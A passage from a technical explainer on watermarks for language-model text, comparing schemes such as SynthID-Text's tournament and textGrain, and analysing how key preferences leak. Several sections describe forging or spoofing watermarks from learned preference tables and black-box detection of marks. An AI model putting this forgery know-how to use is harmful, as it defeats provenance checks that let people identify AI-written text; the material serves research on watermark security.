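The scheme is distortion-free for a single token, but one key fixes the values for each window, so a customer who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice. Repetition can also occur within an answer. If a window recurs and the model's probabilities are similar, the rule picks the same token again, which can recreate the window and cause a loop. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the effect clearly noticeable with prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", where many entries are likely to start from similar tokens.

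TextSeal restores some variety by using two secret keys and choosing between them at random for each token. A given window and set of probabilities can then lead to at most two different tokens. The detector has to average the scores from both keys because the key used for each token is unknown. In the later paper *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) calculate that an even split between the keys reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2.

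AutoMark mixes the keyed value with fresh noise instead:

r̃ = Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(r) + √(1 − ρ²) η)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts r to a value on a bell curve, η is a new random value from the same curve for each candidate at each position, and Φ converts the mixture back to a number between 0 and 1. The operator sets ρ. At ρ = 1 this is Aaronson's rule and the key decides the token, while at ρ = 0 the key has no influence, so there is no watermark. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, r still repeats whenever the window repeats, but the winning token can vary. TextSeal2 applies the same mixing to a combination of two or more keys.

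### A fixed key sequence

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a long list of random numbers as the secret key, with no window. The software takes the numbers in order, one per token, and returns to the start when it reaches the end. Their simplest example is a model with only two tokens, 0 and 1. If the model gives 0 a probability of 0.6, the software writes 0 when the next number on the list is at most 0.6, and 1 otherwise. The preceding words affect the probability but not the number.

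If every answer began at the top of the list, each prompt would have a single fixed answer, so the software starts each answer at a random point. This starting point serves the same purpose as the fresh random number in encryption. The text doesn't contain it, but there are few enough starting points for the detector to try them all, which it couldn't do with a 128-bit random number. The detector compares the passage with the list at each starting point and looks for the best match.

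The detector must search the whole list, so the list can't be very long. The main step of detection takes time proportional to the list's length, and a long list also weakens the test somewhat because it gives more chances for a good accidental match. A list with n entries allows at most n different answers to one prompt.

Two answers can also share part of the list without starting at the same point. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries and each answer has 200 tokens. Two answers overlap if their starting points are fewer than 200 entries apart. The probability of this is 399 in 10,000, or about 4%. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so on average nearly two pairs overlap. Fifty answers contain as many tokens as the list has entries, so by the 51st answer some entries must have been used more than once.

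Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that successive answers look just like ordinary ones from the model as long as no entry in the key's list of random numbers is used twice. Once entries repeat, the same stretch of random numbers recurs. The watermark still favors no particular word after a phrase like "The weather today is cold and", because the next number could be any on the list.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

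*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, the published method on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them. The key and the window determine each token's score in each round. When scores are 0 or 1, a token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and ties are broken at random.

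Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, with scores of 1 and 0. The software draws two candidates. "Grey" can only win if both draws are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time, so "overcast" comes up 75% of the time. In general, if the tokens that score 1 have a total probability of G, one round changes a token's probability from p to

p × (1 + g − G)

where g is the token's own score. Over all keys, if 0 and 1 are equally common, g and G both average one half and cancel out, leaving p. The tournament is therefore distortion-free for a single token, as Gumbel sampling is.

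Raschka (2026) illustrates the starting point with four words after "The weather today is cold and". The scores and final probabilities below are an added example for one possible key:

| Word | Model's probability | Score | After one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 50% | 0 | 32.5% |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 49.5% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 9.75% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 8.25% |

"Overcast" is now more likely than "grey", but all four words are still possible. Real tournaments have several rounds, and Google DeepMind's published code uses a separate key for each. If a second round also favours "overcast" in the two-word example, its chance rises from 75% to about 94%. If the second round favours "grey", the chance of "overcast" falls to about 56%. More rounds can make one word almost certain in some contexts and leave the odds nearly even in others.

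*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an audit of Claude, notes that for given keys, each window of preceding tokens has its own stable direction of preference. The model still draws candidates at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens Claude's version uses, or whether and when it changes keys.

### OpenAI's textGrain

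In Gumbel sampling, the key, the window and the probabilities together determine the token, leaving no randomness. OpenAI's textGrain lets the operator choose how much randomness the key removes. Li Xiang, the technical report's first author, told 樊 that earlier methods could also leave some randomness, but their strength settings didn't directly show how much they had removed.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out the mathematics. At each position the key and the window divide the vocabulary into B blocks and fill a table with B rows and m columns of pseudorandom scores, G(b, j). The software then looks for a joint probability π(b, j) for each block and column. Each row must add up to the model's own probability for that block, and each column must add up to 1/m. Among all the tables that satisfy these conditions, it chooses the one with the highest average score,

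Σ π(b, j) G(b, j)

provided that the column doesn't say too much about the block. The limit is

I(block; column) ≤ β H

where I is the number of bits that knowing the column reveals about the block, H is the entropy of the next token, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets, called the entropy budget. The key then selects a column, and the software draws a block and a token with fresh randomness, using the probabilities in that column. Within a block, tokens keep their original proportions.

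Li's example of "warm" and "cold", which turned an even chance into 70 to 30, fits a table with two blocks and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block with "warm" | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Block with "cold" | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, the model's original probability for that word. If the key selects column 1, "warm" has a 70% chance, and if it selects column 2, "warm" has a 30% chance. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 70 to 30 choice has 0.88 bits. Selecting a column therefore reduces the entropy by 0.12 bits, so β must be at least 0.12 to allow this table. On average over the columns, at least 1 − β of the original entropy remains after the key selects a column.

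When a window recurs under the same key, so do the blocks, the scores and the selected column. The final odds also depend on the model's probabilities, because the software computes a new table for each position. Sander and colleagues note in their TextSeal2 paper that this calculation can't begin until the model has produced its probabilities. They measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal one.

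Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel sampling when heavy editing has left little of the mark and the model is nearly certain of most tokens. They attribute the loss to textGrain's fixed number of columns rather than to its leaving more to chance. They construct a toy scheme that uses up exactly as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't. OpenAI's design may change. The company planned to add details to the technical report after publication, according to Rijo, and Li told 樊 that settings tuned for English, including the entropy budget, would have to be tuned again for Chinese.

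### Masking repeated contexts

The proofs for Gumbel sampling and the tournament apply to one token at a time, so they don't guarantee that a whole answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. If a window occurs twice in one answer, the same pseudorandom values steer both choices, linking them in a way that ordinary sampling would not. This is why Kuditipudi and colleagues, who consider the whole text, call Aaronson's scheme distorting, while Sander and colleagues, who consider a single token, call it distortion-free.

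Repeated-context masking removes the link between word choices that follow the same window of preceding tokens. The software records each window it uses. It applies the watermark the first time a window occurs and samples the next token in the ordinary way if the window occurs again. An answer as a whole then has the same probability, averaged over all keys, as it would without the watermark.

The published designs keep a record of past contexts for only one answer. Sander and colleagues describe a set of windows for each generation in TextSeal, and *AutoMark* has a cache for each request. Google DeepMind's code has a setting for how many past contexts to store, and Desyatirikov reports that the standard implementation starts every answer with an empty history and doesn't check the prompt. He built a variant that checks the prompt and leaves unmarked any phrase the user has already typed.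 Anthropic hasn't published its masking rules, so it's unclear whether Claude does this.

Masking prevents a preference from showing twice in one answer, but the same preference can still show once in each of ten thousand answers. The software keeps no record of earlier answers, so if the window before the gap in "The weather today is cold and…" occurs in all of them, it applies the same preference every time.

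An operator could in principle keep one record for all answers, so that each window would carry the mark only once. With a one-token context and a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 50,000 windows, enough to mark every token in at most 250 answers of 200 tokens. Longer windows would take much longer to run out, but the most common phrases would be used up first, and most later answers would contain some of them unmarked. The operator would also have to share the record among all the computers running the model.

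Other designs handle repeated windows differently. TextSeal can use its other key for the second occurrence, leaving only the third unmarked. One AutoMark variant includes the number of earlier occurrences in the hash, so a repeat gets new random values. Another continues with what remains of the original random values in a way that makes them behave like new ones. All of these designs track repeats only within an answer and start over with the next one.

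It's unclear how much masking matters in practice. Sander and colleagues left it out of their main TextSeal tests, reasoning that windows of three or more tokens rarely repeat. Their TextSeal2 paper says that windows repeat often in code and in long passages of reasoning, which make up much of what people now use language models for.

Detectors keep their own record of the text they have already scored, which prevents false alarms from repeated phrases but doesn't change how the model writes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated run of tokens only once, and the textGrain detector scores only the first occurrence of each window.

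### A repeated preference and a repeated output

Most watermarks repeat a preference for certain words, but the word that appears still depends partly on chance, whereas deterministic encryption repeats the output itself. The more entropy the key removes, the closer a watermark comes to repeating its output too. The table assumes a context where two words would be equally likely without the watermark and the key favours one of them. Its last column gives the chance that two separate answers have the same word there, which would be 50% without a watermark.

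| Design | What fixes the pseudorandom values | Chance of the favoured word | Entropy removed | Two answers agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel sampling | Key and window | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | Key and window | 88% | 47% | 79% |
| Tournament, one round | Key and window | 75% | 19% | 62.5% |
| textGrain, Li's simplified example | Key and window | 70% | 12% | 58% |
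| Fixed key sequence | Key and place on the list | 100% at the same place | 100% at the same place | 100% at the same place, otherwise 50% |

The percentages depend on the settings, so the table isn't a ranking of the designs. A tournament with many rounds can remove far more than 19%, and a green list with a small δ can remove far less than 47%.

An operator can't make the preference arbitrarily weak without losing the watermark. Sander and colleagues prove in their TextSeal2 paper that, in any distortion-free scheme, the evidence a detector gets from a token can't exceed the entropy the key removes from that token. They also compared several designs on an open model, at settings that gave equally varied answers and allowed one false alarm in a thousand. The detectors for textGrain and SynthID-Text each found 89% of 200-token answers, and TextSeal's found 81%. Two designs that work quite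 differently can thus have nearly the same tradeoff between variety and detection.

Even Gumbel sampling doesn't tie a window to one word. In the example with A, B and C, B won although the model gave it a probability of 0.3 and A 0.5. Suppose the same window comes up in an answer to another prompt, and the model now gives A 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The keyed values are still 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, but the scores are now about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.0001, so A wins. An observer who expected B to follow this window again would be wrong, although B still has the highest keyed value. With these keyed values, B beats A whenever B's probability is more than about a fifth of A's.

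Repeating the whole prompt gives the model the same probabilities, so with one key and no added noise, the entire answer repeats. This is the closest a text watermark comes to deterministic encryption, and anyone can see the repetition by comparing two answers. If an answer contains twenty even choices between two words, two unwatermarked answers would agree on all twenty about once in a million times. With a single tournament round that favours one word at every choice, they would agree about once in 12,000 times, and with Gumbel sampling they would always agree. Identical answers don't prove a watermark, however, because a model that always picks the most likely token also repeats itself.

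## What can leak: the watermark's presence, its preferences or its key

A watermark can leak its presence, its preferences or its key. Its presence is the fact that the model marks its text, its preferences are the tokens the key favours in particular contexts, and its key is the secret value from which the software computes every preference. Anyone with the key can work out the preferences, and anyone who knows the preferences knows there is a watermark, but neither inference works in reverse. For example, identical answers to the same prompt suggest that something has fixed the model's random draws, but an observer can't tell from them which tokens the key favours in other contexts, and they give no practical help in finding the key.

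An observer can learn that a watermark is present without learning which words it favours. The simplest way is through an announcement. Anthropic has announced that Claude's text carries a watermark, but the announcement doesn't indicate which words it favours. Statistics can also reveal a watermark's presence. Suppose a weak watermark turns even choices between two words into 60 to 40 choices, and an observer sees 10,000 different contexts twice each. Without a watermark, the two choices would match in about 5,000 contexts, with a standard deviation of 50. With it, they match in about 5,200. An excess of four standard deviations leaves little doubt that the choices are biased. But an observer who tries to name the favoured word in one of those contexts will be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

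Preferences can also leak without the key. The Unigram watermark has a single green list, so someone who knew which of 50,000 tokens are on it would know everything about how the watermark behaves. If a sound pseudorandom function produced the list, that person still couldn't compute the key. The difference matters if the operator uses the same key to derive a different list for another model, for instance by adding the model's name to the function's input. Someone with the key could then compute the new list, but someone with only the old list could not.

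The cryptographers Bogdanov and Rosen make a similar distinction in *Pseudorandom Functions* between recovering a function's key, predicting its values, and merely telling it apart from a random function. They warn that an adversary can do serious damage without the key. Watermark preferences are easier to exploit than this list suggests, because an observer who has recorded what the key favours after "cold and" can reuse that record without predicting any new values.

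*Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* ranks the security of hidden marks in other media in four classes, from lowest to highest: insecurity, key-security, subspace-security and stego-security. Stego-security is named after steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message.

### Encryption and watermarking side by side

| | Deterministic encryption | Keyed text watermark |
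| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to the keyed function | The message | The context and the candidate tokens |
| Output of the function | The ciphertext | Scores for the candidates |
| What an observer sees | The ciphertext | The context and the token the model wrote |
| Noise | None | The model's own probabilities and, in most designs, a random draw |
| Purpose | To hide the message from anyone without the key | To let the key holder recognise the text |

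In both columns, the same input under the same key gives the same output, but what the observer can see differs. An eavesdropper on encrypted messages sees the output and has to work out the input. A reader of watermarked text can already see the input, which is the context, so equality leakage doesn't harm the operator. The reader has to work out the function's output, the scores, from the words.

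A single watermarked word is only weak evidence about the key, whereas a ciphertext with a known plaintext gives an eavesdropper a complete dictionary entry. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose "overcast" or "grey", and one tournament round raises the probability of the word the key favours to 75%. If "overcast" appears once, the odds are 3 to 1 that the key favours it. Each further "overcast" triples those odds, and each "grey" divides them by three. After eight answers with "overcast" and two with "grey", the odds are 3⁶, or 729, to 1. This calculation assumes the observer knows that the two words were equally likely before watermarking. If the model would have chosen "overcast" three times out of four anyway, eight out of ten would be unremarkable.

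The difference in purpose is harder to remove by changing the design. A good cipher leaves no usable connection between the ciphertext and the message, but a watermark has to make the text correlate with the key. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines watermarking by this correlation. Without it, the operator's own detector could not detect the watermark.

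For a single word, the strength of the connection between the key and the word is the entropy that the key removes, which is 0.19 bits when it turns an even choice into 75 to 25. This information is symmetric, so a reader who sees the word gains the same 0.19 bits about which word the key favours. If an operator reduces what the reader learns, the key also has less effect on the choice, which leaves the detector with less evidence. However, the text can contain information that a reader can't feasibly compute from it, and an undetectable watermark relies on this.

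In *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006) argue that watermarking is a form of communication. Cryptographers often assume that the recipient gets exactly the bits that somebody sent, and worry about who else reads or alters them, whereas communications engineers worry about noise. A watermark detector must tolerate a lot of noise, since even genuine marked text contains many unfavoured tokens. That tolerance also helps a forger, whose text only has to match the watermark about as well as genuine marked text does.

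### Why the key stays hidden

Bogdanov and Rosen begin their survey with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester. The program took one sixteen-digit number and returned another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried.

By definition, no practical method can compute a pseudorandom function's key from a list of inputs and values. If one existed, a tester could use it to distinguish a table of the function's values from a table of coin tosses, which the definition rules out. The tester would run the method on part of the table and use the resulting key to compute an entry the method hadn't been given. That entry would match if the table came from the function, but a 128-bit entry would match with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸ if the table came from coin tosses. Collecting more values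 doesn't help, because the definition already covers an adversary who requests as many as a realistic amount of computing time allows.

An observer who sees only marked text has even less information about the key than one who sees the function's values. Anyone with the values could use them to write marked text with their own language model, so a method that found the key from text would also find it from the values. No such method can exist if the function is secure.

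The text contains enough information to identify the key, but the key is safe because finding it would take too much computation. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) proves that identifying which of N keys marked a text requires a number of tokens at least on the order of log N divided by the entropy per token. With 2¹²⁸ keys and one bit of entropy per token, that minimum is roughly 128 tokens, or a long paragraph. Bogdanov and Rosen note that a number of random samples proportional to the key's length is enough, in principle, to learn the keyed function almost perfectly. But trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

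This protection requires a long key. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) points out that T2SMark, a watermark for images, has a master key of only 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possible keys. Some image watermarks have no secret key, and *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) concludes that they have no security.

The function also has to be sound. The SelfHash green-list scheme seeds its generator by multiplying the key by the hashes of two tokens (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*). Recovering the key from the resulting text may well be hard, but the argument above doesn't cover such ad hoc arithmetic.

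### What a forger can do with a table

Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, considered watermarks that add secret patterns, called carriers, to an image or a recording. The software usually generates the carriers from a short seed. They define the key as the carriers rather than the seed, because someone who knows the carriers can already use the hidden channel and "has no interest in getting back to the seed".

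The counterpart in text is a table of contexts and favoured tokens. A detector that counts green tokens gives the same score whether the writer computed them from the key or looked them up. The table can be incomplete and contain some errors. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a forger's table covers 40% of the contexts in a 200-token passage and is right nine times out of ten. Those 80 positions yield 72 green tokens, and the other 120 yield about 60 by chance. The total of 132 gives a z-score of about 4.5, and fewer than one in 100,000 passages by people without such a table would score as high.

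A cipher key with one wrong bit gives completely unrelated output, but a watermark can be defeated with only an approximate copy of its carrier. If the carrier is made up of values that are each plus or minus one, an estimate that gets about 70% of them right is enough to defeat the watermark while leaving the image in good condition. Cox and colleagues calculated the chance of guessing such an estimate at random. For 256 values, their formula implies a chance of about one in 1.8 billion, compared with one in 10⁷⁷ for guessing a 256-bit cipher key exactly. Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, generalized this idea as the effective key length, which they derive from the probability of guessing any key equivalent to the original. By that reasoning, the 256-value carrier has an effective key length of about 31 bits.

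The table may also be implicit in a trained model. Carmona and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a model on watermarked text until it produced the watermark by itself. This worked for schemes with short contexts but was much harder for those with long ones.

A table is still less useful to a forger than the key. It doesn't help in contexts it doesn't cover, so the forger may have to choose wording to suit it, and the table becomes useless when the operator changes the key.

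### Secrecy measured in marked items

If a forger can use an approximate table, the length of the key is a poor measure of a watermark's secrecy. Cayre and colleagues proposed counting the marked items an observer needs to estimate the key accurately enough. They call this number the security level. It builds on Claude Shannon's notion of equivocation, the uncertainty about a key K that remains after n observations:

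H(K | O₁, …, Oₙ) = H(K) − I(K; O₁, …, Oₙ)

H(K) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the key, and the last term is the information that has leaked. Once the remaining uncertainty reaches zero, only one key fits what the observer has seen.

The security level depends on what else the observer has. In the simplest scheme that Cayre and colleagues analyse, the software takes a string of bits from an image and overwrites some of them with a message. The key is the ordered list of overwritten positions. For a 512-bit string and a 64-bit message, the key has about 570 bits of entropy.

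An observer who also knows the hidden messages needs only about nine images to find the key. For each message bit, every image rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions, so nine images reduce their number by a factor of about 2⁹, or 512. An observer who has the unmarked originals instead can compare them with the marked images to see which bits changed. About six images reveal nearly all the positions this way, but not their order, so the observer can destroy a message but can't write a chosen one. If the messages are random, an observer who has only marked images learns nothing from them, however many there are.

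That protection fails if the message is always the same. The 64 overwritten bits then stay constant, while the rest vary from image to image. After ten images, about one of the other 448 would look constant by chance, and after fifteen probably none would. The observer could copy the constant bits into a new image and forge the mark without learning the order of the positions. Text watermarks are closer to this case than to the one with random messages. Their usual message is that the model wrote the text, and under one key they express it through the same preferences every time a context recurs.

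With carriers, the leak is gradual. Every item contains the same faint patterns under different content, so averaging items cancels the content and leaves the patterns. For an observer who knows the messages, Cayre and colleagues give the security level as the number of carriers times the ratio of the content's power to the watermark's. Sixteen carriers with a combined 1% of the content's power would have a level of 1,600 items. The squared error of the observer's estimate of the carriers is inversely proportional to the number of items.

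The same averaging works on words, but faint preferences take much longer to show. Detecting a 55-to-45 preference in a given context takes more than 25 times as many observations as detecting a 75-to-25 preference. The ordinary variety in the model's word choices hides the preference. In their analogy with encryption, Cayre and colleagues likewise treat the watermark signal as the plaintext and the original content as the cipher key, because the content conceals the signal.

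*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) applies the approach to AI image generators that hide a mark in the random noise from which an image starts. Its "security ratio" is the number of marked images an observer needs to estimate a fixed key better than by guessing, divided by the number of values in that noise. The paper's hypothetical attacker is a customer who wants to impersonate another customer, whose images all carry the same identifying code.

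Two established schemes, Gaussian-Shading and PRC, fail this test after one image. Both encrypt the code, but a forger can copy the encrypted version without reading it. Encryption still protects the code's meaning, so whether these schemes count as insecure depends on whether the operator wants to prevent reading or forgery. Gesny and Giboulot's scheme can reach what they call perfect security, but only against a particular method of estimating the key, and a better method might still succeed.

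### Estimating a fixed key sequence

The argument about pseudorandom functions doesn't cover the fixed key sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues, where the secret numbers are the key. One version also puts the vocabulary in a secret order. The software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 in that order, then writes the token whose stretch contains the next secret number.

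Every token therefore narrows down a number. In the two-token example, where the model gives 0 a probability of 0.6, the number is at most 0.6 if the model writes 0. If the same number is used again when 0 has a probability of 0.5, and the model writes 1, the number lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

In *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025), Reynolds, He and colleagues at J.P. Morgan and UCLA used this leak to estimate both the order and the numbers. The June 2025 revision covers four open models, from the small OPT-125M to Llama-3.1-8B. The team compared the p-values of 100 genuine marked texts of 50 tokens with those of 100 unmarked and 100 forged ones. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as well by chance.

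With half of the secret order known, the forgeries had a median p-value of 0.0001 for all four models, the same as genuine marked text. Unmarked text had medians of 0.4 to 0.5. With a quarter of the order known, the medians stayed far below the detection threshold of 0.05, but many individual forgeries failed.

Reynolds and colleagues also prove that the outputs can never fully identify the key. Reversing the secret order and replacing every number x with 1 − x produces the same text, so two mirror-image keys always fit the outputs. They are an extreme case of equivalent keys, because a forger can use either one with exactly the same results.

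The number of queries needed is less clear. Reynolds and colleagues say that a full reconstruction takes tens of thousands, but elsewhere they say that recovering the order takes fewer than 100. Their method learns the order by comparing two tokens at a time, and each comparison yields at most one bit. Identifying the order of a 50,000-token vocabulary takes at least 708,000 bits. The lower figures can therefore only refer to part of such a vocabulary, although recovering part of the order was enough for forgery.

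The attack also needs an operator who uses one order and one sequence throughout, a service that reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and a public detector that reports p-values. In Reynolds and colleagues' description of the scheme, every answer starts with the first number in the sequence. Kuditipudi and colleagues start each answer at a random point, so an observer would also have to work out which numbers produced which answer. The result doesn't transfer directly to Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, because their published designs derive preferences from the context and none of them offers the general public a detector for its hosted models.

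### Four premises for the leakage argument

For watermarks that do use a context, the argument that repetition leads to forgery has four premises:

1. Under one key, the same context always brings the same preferences.
2. Contexts recur often enough for an observer to learn those preferences.
3. The observer can separate the key's preferences from the model's own taste.
4. Knowing the preferences is enough to forge the watermark.

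Premise 1 follows from the watermark's design, and Sander and colleagues note that the detector depends on it. The main objection is that an operator can use many keys or change them. If the mark only has to show that a model wrote the text, the detector can try every key, but each extra key increases the chance of a false alarm. Testing 100 keys, each with a false alarm rate of one in a million, gives a combined rate of about one in 10,000. Gesny and Giboulot add that changing keys is harder when the mark also identifies a customer, because the decoder has to determine which key gives the correct message.

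Premise 2 holds for short contexts but is doubtful for long ones, although long contexts also make a watermark easier to damage by editing. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the prominent green-list schemes ignore the order of the tokens in the window, so an observer can combine the evidence from all six orders of three different tokens.

One objection to premise 3 is that outsiders rarely have the same model without its watermark. Jovanović and colleagues considered two substitutes. The first is text the model wrote before the company introduced the watermark, and public collections of such text already exist for ChatGPT and Claude. The second is text from a different model, which made no notable difference to their results. This is probably because the two models' word preferences differ in ways unrelated to the key, so the errors partly cancel over a whole passage. But these tests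 involved green lists, and a fainter watermark preference would be easier to confuse with an ordinary difference between models.

In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, more than 80% of forgeries passed as watermarked, which supports premise 4. But a forgery can pass a test that counts green tokens and still differ from genuine marked text. *Discovering spoofing attempts on language model watermarks* reports that all current forgery methods that learn from marked text leave traces that statistical tests can reliably find. This is a serious objection if the operator runs such tests, though it applies only to the methods known at the time. A forger with a more complete table might leave fewer traces.

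*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives the writing software a secret key and the detector a separate verification key, as in a digital signature. With this design, knowing what the detector looks for should not be enough to produce watermarked text. The design still has to allow for someone who copies a long genuine passage and puts other text around it, because the detector is right to recognise the copied part.

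## Telling from outside that a model is watermarked

An observer who wants to learn which words a key favours first needs to know that the model has a watermark. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced theirs, but an announcement doesn't prove that the mark is active in a particular model or product, and other companies might not announce theirs. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone who sees only a model's answers can tell that it is watermarked. Their observer can't change the model's settings, doesn't see its probabilities and has no unmarked copy for comparison.

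The team built a separate test for each of the three main families of watermark. One checks for a bias that depends on the last few tokens, one for too few different answers to the same prompt, and one for behaviour that changes when a context repeats.

### A bias that follows the last few tokens

With a green list or a tournament, the last few tokens determine which words the key favours, and the text before them has no influence. The test therefore combines several openings with several contexts and lets the model finish each combination with a word from a short list. These invented figures show the share of answers that end in "overcast":

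| Opening | Context A | Context B | Context C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | 72% | 31% | 70% |
| Diary | 65% | 24% | 66% |
| News report | 78% | 35% | 74% |

The model uses "overcast" more often in a news report than in a diary, which is an ordinary difference in style. But in every row, the word's share drops sharply after context B. A watermark would produce a preference like this, which depends only on the last few tokens.

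Gloaguen and colleagues write the probability p of a word as log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d + e

Here a is the model's baseline tendency to choose the word, d is a shift that depends only on the context, and e is noise that differs between combinations. The shift d is zero in every column without a watermark, but can be +δ or −δ with a green list.

The team used ten openings and nine contexts, with 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. They flagged the combinations where the word was unusually common or rare for its row, then checked whether the flags were concentrated in particular columns. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the 90 values 10,000 times and repeated the count. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the flags were at least as concentrated as in the real grid.

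### Too few different answers

A fixed key sequence leaves no such bias, but with K possible starting points it limits one prompt to at most K different answers. The chance that n answers all miss a given starting point is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so the expected number of different answers is

R(n) = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

With K = 256, a watermarked model should give about 162 different answers to 256 requests. An unmarked model should give 256 different answers if the prompt is open-ended and the passages are long enough, so about 94 repeats are easy to notice.

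The observer can detect the watermark without exhausting the list. For K = 2,048, the formula predicts about 791 different answers to 1,000 requests, and the team's test detected sequences of that length with 1,000 requests. At the other extreme, Gumbel sampling with one key and no added noise behaves like K = 1.

An unmarked model whose answers vary little would also repeat itself. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such repeats become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. They estimate that a little over 200 tokens is enough to avoid them, even at settings that make a model unusually predictable. They used 50 tokens in most of their tests and 75 for Claude 3, whose answers were less varied.

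### Behaviour that changes once a context has occurred

Some designs store contexts from earlier answers and leave the next word unmarked when one recurs. An observer can then collect marked and unmarked choices from the same model. In DiPmark, one of the schemes the team tested, the key can turn an even choice between two words into 80 to 20 the first time a context occurs, but the choice is even again once the context is in the cache. The observer would see the favoured word about 60 times in 75 answers with a new context and about 38 times in 75 with a cached one. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives the probability of a gap this large arising by chance.

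This test only works if the cache lasts from one answer to the next and the operator clears it occasionally. It would find no difference with Google's published code, which keeps no such cache. An operator could keep one cache for all answers to stop preferences from recurring, but observers could then use this test instead.

### Results on open models

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and seven watermark variants, including two kinds of green list and two kinds of fixed sequence. They report that each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 only when the model had the kind of watermark that test was designed for. Their detailed results show two misses, both on Qwen2-7B, where two of the eight green-list settings had median p-values of 0.12 and 0.18.

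The tests are also less reliable in some settings than the medians suggest. With one weak green list on Llama 2 13B, the test detected the watermark in 54% of runs. On the same model, the cache test detected DiPmark at its weaker setting in 56% of runs. On unmarked models, the three tests raised a false alarm in at most 10% of runs for any model and setting, at a threshold where 5% would be expected.

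The context test also detected Google's SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value over 100 runs that rounded to 0.000. But the part of the text that the team controlled had to be exactly as long as the watermark's context. This part was repetitive, so a longer stretch would have repeated a context and triggered masking.

At OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o, the context test cost under $3, the distinct-answer test about 30 cents and the cache test about 10 cents.

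A successful test can also reveal how the watermark works. The team used the same answers to estimate the strength of a green list and the length of a fixed sequence. Their estimates ranged from 256 to 259 for sequences of 256 numbers, and from 1,831 to 2,107 for sequences of 2,048. With 5,000 more queries, they found the context length of a simple green list on three models. These results don't identify the favoured words in contexts the observer hasn't tried, but they would help someone plan how to learn them.

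### Crafted prompts

In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) looked for one method that works on both context-based watermarks and fixed sequences. They chose pairs of questions that tend to have the same answers and had the model write a few unrelated words before each answer. These words supply the context, so the observer can compare how the same change of context affects the answers to both questions.

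Suppose a model gives a certain answer to one question 60% of the time after context A and 30% after context B, and gives the same answer to a second question 55% of the time after A and 28% after B. The gaps, 30 and 27 percentage points, are nearly equal. A watermark should produce matching gaps because the key makes the same words more likely for both questions, while the gaps in an unmarked model should be unrelated sampling noise. Liu and colleagues expressed the match as a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

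On nine open models, unmarked versions averaged 0.03 and six context-based watermarks averaged between 0.37 and 0.85. Gumbel sampling scored highest, as expected, because its key can fully determine the word. Fixed sequences scored 0.03, the same as the unmarked versions, because the context doesn't affect them.

To detect the watermarks that the simpler method missed, the team had the model choose its own opening words at random. Answers with the same opening usually come from the same place in the key sequence, so the text after the opening also shares the same random numbers. This method detected all eight watermarks, with average scores from 0.25 to 0.81. It needed about 10,000 answers, compared with 1,000 for the simpler method.

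The scores are more informative than the statistical confidence Liu and colleagues attach to them. They estimated each score's spread from only three runs and got z-scores as high as 12,702, probably because the three runs happened to agree closely.

Crafted prompts can reveal a watermark that counting distinct answers misses. An operator can add fresh randomness to a fixed sequence, so that one starting point leads to many answers. In a test of such a variant, counting distinct answers missed the watermark at all but the most predictable setting, while the crafted prompts found it every time. The operator's own detector worked as well as it did without the added randomness.

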